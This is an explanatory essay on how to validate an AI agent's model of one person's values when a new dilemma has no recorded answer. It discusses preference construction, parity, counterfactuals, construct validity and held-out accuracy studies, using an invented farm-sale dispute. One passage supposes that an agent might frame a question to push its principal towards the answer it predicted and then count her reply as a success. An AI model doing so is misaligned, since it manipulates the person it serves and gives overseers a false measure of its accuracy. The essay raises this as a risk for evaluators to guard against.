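# Validating a model of one person's values when new dilemmas have no known right answer

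## What a model of one person's values is, and why a new dilemma has no recorded right answer

A value model is any system that predicts what one person would choose or approve. It can be an equation with half a dozen fitted weights, or a large language model (the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot) working from an interview with the person. An AI agent, a program that acts for its user with little supervision, needs a value model when it has to decide something its instructions do not cover, which can happen even on simple errands. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never ruled out.

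An agent's principal is the person it acts for. The term comes from agency law, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). A program, unlike a human agent, does not agree to anything. A human agent owes the principal loyalty, confidentiality and candour, and must stay within the authority granted. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,764 paired test scenarios for AI agents that bargain for a user, expresses the limit on authority as a mandate with two thresholds, which separate what the agent may accept alone from what it must ask about. Such a mandate settles the cases its author foresaw. In other cases, the agent needs an estimate of what its principal values. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose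 judgment the system represents. Two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they accept different trade-offs.

In an invented case, Maya's brother wants to sell the family farm to pay for their father's care, and Maya disagrees. She has asked an AI agent to speak for her in the dispute and, if it can, to settle it. The agent's value model draws on a record of several hundred ordinary decisions she has made about money and family, such as how she split the cost of a holiday, which cousin she lent money to and which she refused, and how much she saves each month. None of these decisions resembles the sale of the farm.

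Most of those decisions are routine choices, meaning that they are familiar, Maya's values all support the same option, and most people would agree with her. The farm is a contested choice, one on which people disagree or the principal's own values conflict (for example, her father's comfort and the land he spent his life on). Because it is also unlike anything she has decided before, it is a novel dilemma. It has no ground truth, meaning no independent record of the right answer to score the agent's prediction against.

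### How researchers build value models

One method fits weights to choices. A researcher shows the person many pairs of options, describes each option by a few features, and looks for the weights that best reproduce the person's answers. In the simplest version each option receives a score,

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is a feature of the option and each $w$ is the importance the person attaches to it. The model predicts that the person will pick the option with the higher score. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, examined this approach for the allocation of donor kidneys, where the features include the years of life a patient would gain, the number of dependents and the time on the waiting list. They interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they chose between pairs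 of patients. Many said that weighing priorities was close to what they did, though they could not supply exact weights. Half of them, however, used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum of the raw numbers cannot express. One participant counted dependents only as present or absent, on the ground that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do.

A language model can imitate a person's choices without explicit weights. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then put the transcript, the person's survey answers or both in the model's prompt and told it to imitate that person. Ellis and Huang used far less information about each person, either 13 past choices between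 pairs of lotteries or a short written description of how the person likes to choose. The past choices were somewhat more informative, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It continues a finished language model's training on a smaller, specialised body of text, so that the output takes on features of that text. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a model on one patient's emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers, so that doctors and relatives could query it once the patient could no longer decide. They knew of no one who had yet built or tested such a system.

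Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual members of small groups who were looking for a consensus statement on a political question. They also proposed a measure of how good such a stand-in is. An exact copy of the person's words is more than the task requires, since much of the wording makes no difference to the outcome. On the other hand, small errors in what the stand-in says can compound over several rounds. They therefore compare outcomes:

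$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^*,\tau\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde{\pi},\tau\big]\Big)$$

In this expression, $\pi^*$ is how the people themselves would behave, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves when the model replaces one or more of them. The procedure $\tau$ turns everyone's contributions into an outcome $\omega$, $Q$ is what that outcome is worth to each participant, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the size of the gap between the two expected values. A better representative has a smaller worst gap. This measure suits Maya because she cares more about the settlement than about whether the agent sounds like her. But it depends on $\pi^*$, which here means how Maya herself would have argued over the farm, and nobody has observed that.

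### Three things that "accurate" can mean

An evaluator who calls a value model accurate may mean that it predicts what the principal would say if asked now, what she would choose in the real situation, or what she would endorse after reflection. For Maya, these could all differ. Suppose she would say on a questionnaire that the farm must stay in the family. With her father's savings gone and the care home's invoice in front of her, she would sign the sale. After a month of going through the accounts and talking with her father, she would endorse selling the outlying fields and keeping the house. An agent that insisted on keeping the whole farm would match only her questionnaire answer.

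Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals or values, have made similar distinctions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what the user intends. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) summarises two more possibilities he listed, revealed preferences (what the user's behaviour shows they prefer) and informed preferences (what the user would want if rational and informed).

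Experiments have measured the gap between what people say they would do and what people actually do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers £20 and 20 chances to spend up to £1 of it on weakening or stopping a painful electric shock to another person. Whatever the volunteers kept could grow to as much as £200. The 20 people who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, while 26 others who only read a description of the situation said they would keep £1.53. The two groups were different people, so the result does not show that any one person contradicted themselves. The written description left out much of the context, and when the researchers restored it step by step in a second study, the imagined answers moved closer to the real behaviour.

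Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes a study that followed the same people from hypothetical dilemmas to a real one. They first answered questions about harming one person to spare several. Two weeks later, in a laboratory, they could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or direct it to a third volunteer instead. Their earlier answers matched their choices only modestly. The study's abstract, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, describes the prediction as moderate and adds that about a third of participants switched when they faced the dilemma again, mainly to spread the harm evenly. In an earlier experiment with mice, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, hypothetical answers did not predict the real decision. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the overall evidence "rather mixed" and notes that many studies took only one answer and one act from each person.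 Single measurements carry a lot of error, so some of the apparent difference between hypothetical answers and real choices may be noise.

The gap can also appear when little is at stake. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in an AI system's replies with how they rated 29,347 replies. People who said they valued a quality favoured systems that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favour the individual replies that scored higher on textual measures of that quality.

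A person may not endorse a choice that she would make. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) discusses a patient who always refused needles and who is now unconscious and needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused out of a religious conviction about invasive procedures, her surrogate (the person who decides for her) has a strong reason to refuse too. If she refused out of a fear that she regretted and thought baseless but never overcame, her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to withhold the drug. A model that learned from her behaviour would correctly predict in both cases that she would choose to refuse the antibiotics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same objection to building AI systems on revealed preferences, which may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has learned to settle for).

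### Why the answer may be missing

Often nobody has observed the person's answer. Earp and colleagues open with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a cardiac arrest and six months later is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no advance directive (a record of treatment wishes made ahead of time), and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted tube feeding to continue. S may well have had an opinion, but no one asked for it. Like S, most incapacitated patients who need treatment never faced similar circumstances while competent, as Phillips and Wendler note. Maya's case is easier because the agent could ask her, but her reply would show only what she says now, which is one of the three things an evaluator might want to know.

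In other cases the person has no view yet. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion they had already expressed, and 6 voiced uncertainty about their judgments, some adding that more information might change them. One participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but later began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. The sample is small, and the researchers chose two of the three comparisons because many people in an earlier study had given unstable answers to them, so the proportions are weak evidence about moral decisions in general. The interviews do show people forming views as they talked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats this as normal in new contexts, where people turn latent values into concrete preferences by reflecting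 on them. If Maya is in that position, she has no settled opinion about the farm for the agent to find, and it is a separate question whether anyone could predict the opinion she will reach.

Finally, people dispute which of the three answers counts. Surrogates in medicine are usually told to choose what the patient would have chosen if competent. The philosopher Daniel Brudney would have the surrogate continue the life the patient led, while Phillips and Wendler prefer the life the patient valued. They describe a man who loved his family but who, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry and ignored their interests, and regretted it every time. A surrogate continuing the life he led would ignore his family again, while one promoting the life he valued would take them into account. Phillips and Wendler argue that the value of controlling one's own life lies in making the choices oneself.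 A surrogate's guess cannot restore that, but a surrogate can still act on what the patient cared about.

The argument does not carry over easily to Maya. Phillips and Wendler restrict it to people who can no longer decide, and they hold that a competent adult's decision deserves respect even when it is inconsistent with that adult's own values. Maya is competent, so an agent that replaced the choice she would make with one she would endorse on reflection would need some other justification, such as her prior consent to being represented that way. The dispute also affects scoring. There seems to be one correct answer if the standard is what she would choose, but several settlements might be equally consistent with the life she values. If Maya would have sold the land and the agent proposed leasing it, the agent has made an error by the first standard and perhaps none by the second.

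### Held-out tests, retests and ceilings

Some researchers deal with the missing answer by testing models on simulated people whose values they specify. *AllotNet* (2026), which models how people allocate humanitarian aid, notes that real preference data come with "no answer key". It therefore creates an artificial population with hidden moral types and biases, runs it through the same software that collects answers from respondents, and scores the model on whether it recovers the numbers set in advance. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* also uses a simulated principal. Success on such a test shows that a method can recover the kind of values built into the simulation, but not whether Maya's values are of that kind.

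With a real person, evaluators use recorded decisions instead. A held-out test withholds some of the principal's decisions from the model and scores how well the model predicts them. Ellis and Huang did this with a second set of 13 lottery choices. *Work Agents* recommends such tests for any system that represents a particular professional, using cases that the person judged from comparable information. A retest asks the person the same questions again, after two weeks in the study by Park and colleagues. The retest agreement is the share of questions that the person answers the same way both times. The ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that the person's own answers vary. If Maya splits one bill evenly and an identical bill by income a month later, a model that gives the same answer for both must get at least one of them wrong.

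## Theoretical arguments about whether there is a right answer to predict

Nobody has recorded what Maya would decide about the farm, and psychologists and philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that a single right answer already exists. She may form an answer only when someone asks her, or several answers may be equally correct. An evaluator who scores a model of her values has to take a view on this, because it affects what counts as a correct prediction.

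### Preferences that people construct while choosing

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often have no preference until they are asked for one. He compares such preferences to pitches called by a baseball umpire who says "they ain't nothing till I call them".

In one of these experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet in one pair gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose a bet and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They chose each bet about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price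 on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

Such reversals violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. The economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. They also remained when other researchers made one bet worth more than the other. They disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This limits the finding, but it gives little reason to expect consistent answers from Maya, since she will decide what happens to the farm only once and nobody will correct her.

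The same thing happens with public decisions. When researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to favour the consideration they find most important and easiest to defend. So Maya might put her father's care first if the agent asks her to choose, but name a price for the land that implies the opposite.

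Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments, rather than all options. In a later collection of research, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise ask whether people must "sometimes" build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Simon et al. (2008) add that people often change their preferences while deciding. If so, Maya may have stable answers to the ordinary questions in her record but none yet about the farm. The model's high score on the ordinary questions would then not be evidence that she already has an answer about the farm.

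Constructed answers can still be predictable, because the reversals follow a pattern. An evaluator can fix the method of asking and check whether the model predicts the answer Maya gives. Using several methods is better, because the evaluator can also test whether the model predicts how her answers shift between them. But a match under one method does not reveal her true preference. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, and warned that calling this "overpricing" did not mean that the choice was the true preference and the price was the mistake.

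Slovic suggests judging the process. With two colleagues, he had argued that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should work as architects, who build a defensible statement of value, and not as archaeologists, who uncover one. A validator would then check whether the agent helped Maya reach a view by steps she could inspect and challenge. The philosopher MacLean warned that doctors help to create a patient's preference when they explain the options, and that they must avoid dominating the patient. An agent that frames the question for Maya could likewise push her towards the answer it had predicted and then count her reply as a success.

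### Options that have no single ranking

Maya could know exactly what she cares about and still be unable to rank selling the farm against keeping it. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes three common reactions to such cases. Some philosophers think that one option must be better, or the two exactly equal, even if nobody can tell which. Others think the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. A third group thinks that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that these are borderline cases.

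The main argument for incomparability uses a small improvement. Suppose neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a philosopher is better for you. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, yet it still does not seem better than the career in philosophy. If the two careers had been equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So neither is better and they are not equal. Chang credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa and notes that Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used it.

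One objection is that the chooser may simply not know which career is better. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. You seem to know everything relevant, and you have authority over what tastes better to you. She also describes a hiring committee that compares two philosophers' published work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for its verdict, and that anyone who says it must be mistaken needs to explain why careful people make this mistake so often. The taste example is more convincing than the committee example. Maya's case resembles both, because she has some authority over what matters to her but could be wrong about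 how her father would fare in the care home.

Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds in such cases, but denies that this makes the options incomparable. To compare Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, she imagines a line of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Chang says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par". Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that her argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as the heap paradox exploits the vagueness of "heap" to seem to prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a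 heap.

The evaluator does not have to decide between Raz and Chang, since on either view both selling and keeping the farm may be acceptable. Maya could say which settlements she would accept and which she would rule out, and the evaluator would check whether the model sorts them the same way. The evaluator has to count both settlements the model wrongly accepts and settlements it wrongly rejects. Checking only that the model's proposal is acceptable to Maya is too easy a test if she would accept nearly anything, and a model that accepted every settlement would never reject one that she accepts. Her range should be recorded as a list of settlements rather than a band of scores, because Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity cannot be represented by giving each option an interval of value.

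Ordinary records of choices don't show whether another option would have done as well. If Maya chose between two equally acceptable schools for her son, the record contains only the school she picked. An evaluator can look for such cases by improving one option a little. If a slightly higher offer for the farm leaves Maya as undecided as before, she was probably not indifferent between the options, though she may have been unsure which was better.

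### What she would have decided

Suppose the agent sells the farm and Maya's cousin complains that Maya would have kept it. The complaint is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both developed a theory on which the cousin is right if Maya keeps the farm in the possible situations where she makes the decision and everything else is as close to reality as possible.

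Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about ties, in which two possible situations seem equally close to reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives the example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi might have been French, and neither change seems closer to reality. Lewis concluded that neither "Bizet would have been Italian" nor "Verdi would have been French" is true. Stalnaker held that the ordinary notion of similarity is imprecise, and that every way of making it precise selects one situation as the closest, which makes one of the two statements true. Because nothing settles which way to use, neither statement is definitely true, but it is true that one or the other holds.

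Lewis could point out that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian, and Verdi might have been French. If "might" rules out "would not", neither composer would definitely have changed nationality. Stalnaker replied that "might" usually expresses uncertainty about the whole statement. Ordinary speech also supports him. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be telling you that you would die. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz note in *Illusions of Commutativity* that apparently strong evidence of this kind has recently made Stalnaker's principle more popular. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis and insists that denying that something would happen is different from asserting that it would not. Quine, who introduced the example of the composers, doubted that any coherent theory of such statements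 is possible, and Rieger repeats that doubt.

If Maya is evenly torn, "she would have sold" and "she would have kept it" are both false on Lewis's theory, so her agent is wrong if it asserts either. On Stalnaker's theory, neither prediction is definitely right or definitely wrong. Some of the uncertainty arises because "if Maya had decided" doesn't specify whether she decides today or next month, or whether her brother is in the room. The evaluator can remove that uncertainty by describing the situation in more detail, but some will remain if Maya could choose either option in exactly the same situation.

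A probability is a natural answer for a person who could go either way. Most people say there is a 50% chance that a coin nobody flipped would have landed heads. Stalnaker's supporters count this in his favour, since the chances of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" then add up to 100%. An evaluator can avoid that dispute by asking the model for the chance that Maya sells, given that she is the one who decides. Over many recorded decisions, she should choose the predicted option in about 70% of the cases where the model gave it a 70% chance. A single decision about the farm could not show whether 70% was a good estimate.

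Both philosophers agree that if a coin is flipped and lands heads, the claim "if the coin were flipped, it would land heads" is true. By the same principle, once Maya has made a decision, a prediction of what she would decide is either right or wrong, however torn she was. A test on past decisions therefore always has an answer to score against, but when she was torn, the score depends partly on luck.

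### What a fully informed Maya would want

Another approach replaces the missing answer with an idealised one. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, motivates it with the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. The new desire looks like an improvement. Philosophers including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed this idea into a theory of what is good for a person. As Norlin (1995) summarises it in a review, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and in imagination, her situation and the various ways her life might go. This imagined self is her ideal adviser. Maya's adviser would have to understand what it is like to sell the land and visit her father in a good home, and to keep the land and nurse him herself.

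Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, on the forum LessWrong, outlines Sobel's argument. If the adviser does not live the possible lives, it may miss what only experience can reveal. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, it no longer experiences each life as Maya would, because she would face losing the farm without memories of a dozen other lives. If it forgets each life before the next, its verdicts from inside different lives may conflict, and something else must decide between them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limits the theory removes play a basic part in shaping how people can value things.

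Most of the replies lower the standard. Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on the adviser never making a mistake, and that any moral theory would fail such a test. The philosopher Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must live a life to assess it. Murphy allows that a theory that required less information might escape the objections. One commenter on Gwern's outline accepts that the verdicts conflict. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, and the evaluator would again have a range of acceptable answers.

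Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal standpoint as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all of a person's possible lives. She objects that Maya may have no reason to obey an adviser who sees things this way. A person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and an adviser changed by so much knowledge might be indifferent to the family history that matters to Maya. Rosati adds that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments*, replies that these ideals are themselves among her motives. If Maya wants to be a more patient daughter than she is, her adviser starts from that wish too. This answers the objection about ideals better than the one about indifference, since an ideal could also fade as the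 adviser learned more.

David Enoch questions why one would consult an informed self. People keep a watch in working order because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it noon, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Maya first if her judgment tracks something independent of it. If her informed judgment is what makes an option good for her, that reason no longer applies, and the theory needs another reason to prefer her informed judgment to her current one.

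No evaluator can build an ideal adviser, so validation would test a limited process of reflection. The evaluator lists what Maya does not yet know, such as the farm's debts and her father's wishes, gives her the information over an agreed period, and checks whether the model predicted how her view would change. The evaluator must also justify the list and the length of the period, and if Maya constructs her preference as she reads, the order of the documents may affect it. Tests that rely on her later approval face a separate problem, because living with the outcome could change her values again.

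### Construct validation

Psychologists have long had to test measures of qualities that have no adequate standard of comparison. They cannot check an anxiety questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety the way an employer can check a selection test against later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out a method for such cases. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that the researcher supposes people have and that shows in their behaviour. The researcher states a theory of how the construct relates to other things, derives predictions from it, and tests the predictions together. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of relations in the theory a nomological network.

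They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) By itself, this result could mean that the test measures either anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are, 0.55 with how badly the students think under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Psychiatric patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher than other groups. Scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. No single result establishes that the test measures anxiety, but it is hard to find another attribute that would produce all of them.

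For Maya, the construct might be the priority she gives to her relatives' welfare over the family's property. The theory could predict that she would sell an heirloom to pay for a cousin's operation but not for his holiday, that people who know her well would describe her this way, and that her answers would not depend on whether she likes the person who asks. If the value model gets all of these right, rival explanations, such as that it gives the answer most people would give, become less plausible. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successes in very different situations than to many successes in similar ones, so one correct prediction about the heirloom would add more than ten about shared bills. This is because each new kind of prediction depends on a different part of the theory.

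Under this method, high agreement between two occasions can count for or against a measure, depending on what the theory predicts. If Maya forms her view of the farm as she thinks about it, a model whose prediction stays the same through a month of her reflection is suspect.

Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose Maya refuses to sell the heirloom to pay for the operation, contrary to the prediction. The value model may be wrong about her, the theory may be wrong about how people with her priorities behave, or she may have misunderstood the question. Cronbach and Meehl allow the researcher to revise either the measure or the theory, provided that fresh data test the revision, because otherwise almost any failure could be explained away. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that it is still unclear which criteria a measure must meet to have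 construct validity. An evaluator can reduce the problem by writing down before the test which results would count against the model.

Even a long run of correct predictions does not settle the answer in a new case. Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" Suppose one theory is that Maya always puts relatives before property, and another is that she does so unless the property is land her family has worked for generations. None of her recorded decisions involved such land, so both theories fit every result so far, but they give opposite answers about the farm.

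Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with a questionnaire that matches people's interests to occupations. Most students with high engineering scores were working as engineers 19 years later. If thirty interest scores all predicted careers this well, they argue, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. One success justifies much less confidence, because an interest in engineering may settle early while interests in art or management are still changing. Maya's record has the same limitation if it covers only matters on which her views settled long ago. Broader tests could raise the probability that the model is right about the farm, but they could not supply her answer, and she may not have a determinate one.

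Until there is enough evidence for a test, Cronbach and Meehl see "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions". They would use it only to suggest things about a person that other evidence must then confirm. Few family decisions are more terminal than selling a farm, and the most direct further evidence is Maya's answer when the agent asks her.

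## Tests on held-out decisions

To run a held-out test on a model of Maya's values, the evaluator splits the record of her decisions, for example into 240 for building the model and 60 for testing it. The developer uses only the 240 to fit the model's weights, fine-tune it or write its prompt. The model then predicts each of the other 60 decisions from a description of the situation, and the evaluator scores the predictions against what Maya did.

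The test depends on the 240 decisions not revealing any of the 60. If the 60 include a loan to a cousin and the 240 include the cousin's repayment, the model can work out that Maya made the loan without capturing anything about her values. Park and colleagues looked for similar overlaps before testing how well a model could predict survey answers from an interview. They checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question, first with a language model and then by hand, and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

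The evaluator also has to choose what to hold out. A random 60 decisions will resemble the other 240, whereas holding out every decision about Maya's father makes the test harder and more like the farm dilemma. Some researchers hold out people instead, training a model on other people's answers to a question and then predicting a new person's answer to the same question. All of these tests produce a "held-out accuracy", but they measure different abilities, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

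### High scores that use nothing about the person

For answers on a rating scale, a common scoring rule takes the average gap between prediction and answer, divides it by the width of the scale and subtracts the result from one. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 1 to 7 and answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. A predictor that says 5 for everyone is wrong by one point twice. Its mean error is 0.4, which is 6.7% of the six-point width, so it scores 93.3%. It has used no information about any of the five. Two other predictors do worse:

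| | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | |
| 5 for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 93.3% |
| A and E swapped | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 86.7% |
| One point too low | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 83.3% |

The swapped predictions have the right average and spread, but they get the two unusual people the wrong way round. The predictions in the last row receive the lowest score of the three, even though they correctly identify who is more favourable than the others and who is less, and adding one point to each would make them perfect.

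An item-mean baseline predicts that everyone will give the average human answer to a question (survey researchers call a question an "item"). When the answers are categories rather than numbers, it predicts the most common answer. The baseline scores well wherever people mostly agree, and Maya's routine choices are by definition those on which most people would agree with her. A model could therefore predict 90% of them and have learned only what people in general do.

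Correlation avoids the problem if the evaluator calculates it across people, one question at a time. It then measures whether people who gave higher answers also received higher predictions, so predicting the same answer for everyone gets no credit. A correlation across one person's answers still has the problem, because nearly everyone rates certain things high and others low, and a model that reproduces the average answers will also match much of any individual's pattern.

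### Interviews and surveys of 1,052 Americans

The most favourable large-scale results come from Park and colleagues. Their participants took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and had it predict 150 of the answers, after removing those answers from its input. The last column below gives the normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the agreement between the participants' own two sets of answers.

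| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | not reported |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 77% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 88% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* gave a normalised accuracy of 85%, which other writers still quote. Park and colleagues obtained 83% with interviews, 82% with surveys, 86% with both and 71% with demographics using the older model GPT-4o. The newer model scored five or six points higher in each case.

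The 92% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer already achieves about 75% on the same scale (59.3 divided by 79.5). A better comparison measures improvement over that guess. The participants' own consistency is 20.2 points higher than the guess. The interview alone closes half of that gap, the interview and survey together close two thirds, and demographics close about a twentieth. So the detailed records added a good deal of information about individuals, and a developer who knew only Maya's age, sex, region and politics would have had almost none.

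In a further test with 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each model's answers with the participant's own and with those of a generic model that had no information about the person. The model given demographics agreed with the generic model on 75% of questions and with the participant on 61%. The model given the interview and the survey agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the participant on 73%.

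Some of the success involved finding or inferring facts. Using a language model, the researchers estimated that the interviews contained explicit answers to about 10% of the survey questions, and explicit or implied answers to about 40%. For example, one participant had been on disability benefits for 17 years, and so presumably had no supervisor at work. The interviews contained explicit or implied answers to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes, including 1% with explicit answers. Even when the interview contained no explicit or implied answer, the model did about five points better than one given demographics. That advantage is more relevant to Maya's agent, which will need her attitudes more often than her employment history.

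When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But using a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves gave an accuracy of 59.7%, hardly better than always predicting the most common answer. If Maya's agent had only a profile she typed into a settings page, its predictions might be little better than guesses about people in general.

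The results were worse when money was at stake. Participants' choices in five economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger or entrust to one, affected what they earned. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the sample's average choice gave a mean error of 0.28. The models' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, and adding interviews and surveys did not reduce them, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour under particular incentives. There was a similar gap in the electric-shock experiment, where volunteers kept far more money than others said they would keep. Selling a farm also puts money at stake, so the survey results are probably too optimistic a guide to it.

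*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of personalities, calls the study the strongest evidence available on fidelity to a particular person, but describes the measure as deliberately narrow. The study compared the models only with the participants' recorded answers. Nobody who knew the participants judged the models, and the study did not follow the participants over a longer period. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

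### New questions for the same people

Companies and researchers often call a language model that imitates a real person a digital twin. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, introduced Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building them. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again.

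Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that nobody had compared these twins with simpler predictions. Their team, which includes several of the dataset's creators, invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers gave each twin its person's full record and asked it the same questions. They included new material, which reduces the risk, present with any well-known survey, that the questions were in the language model's training data.

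The twins scored 74.8%. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. Even random answers scored 62.9%. Hundreds of answers about each person thus improved the score by 1.4 points over no personal information at all.

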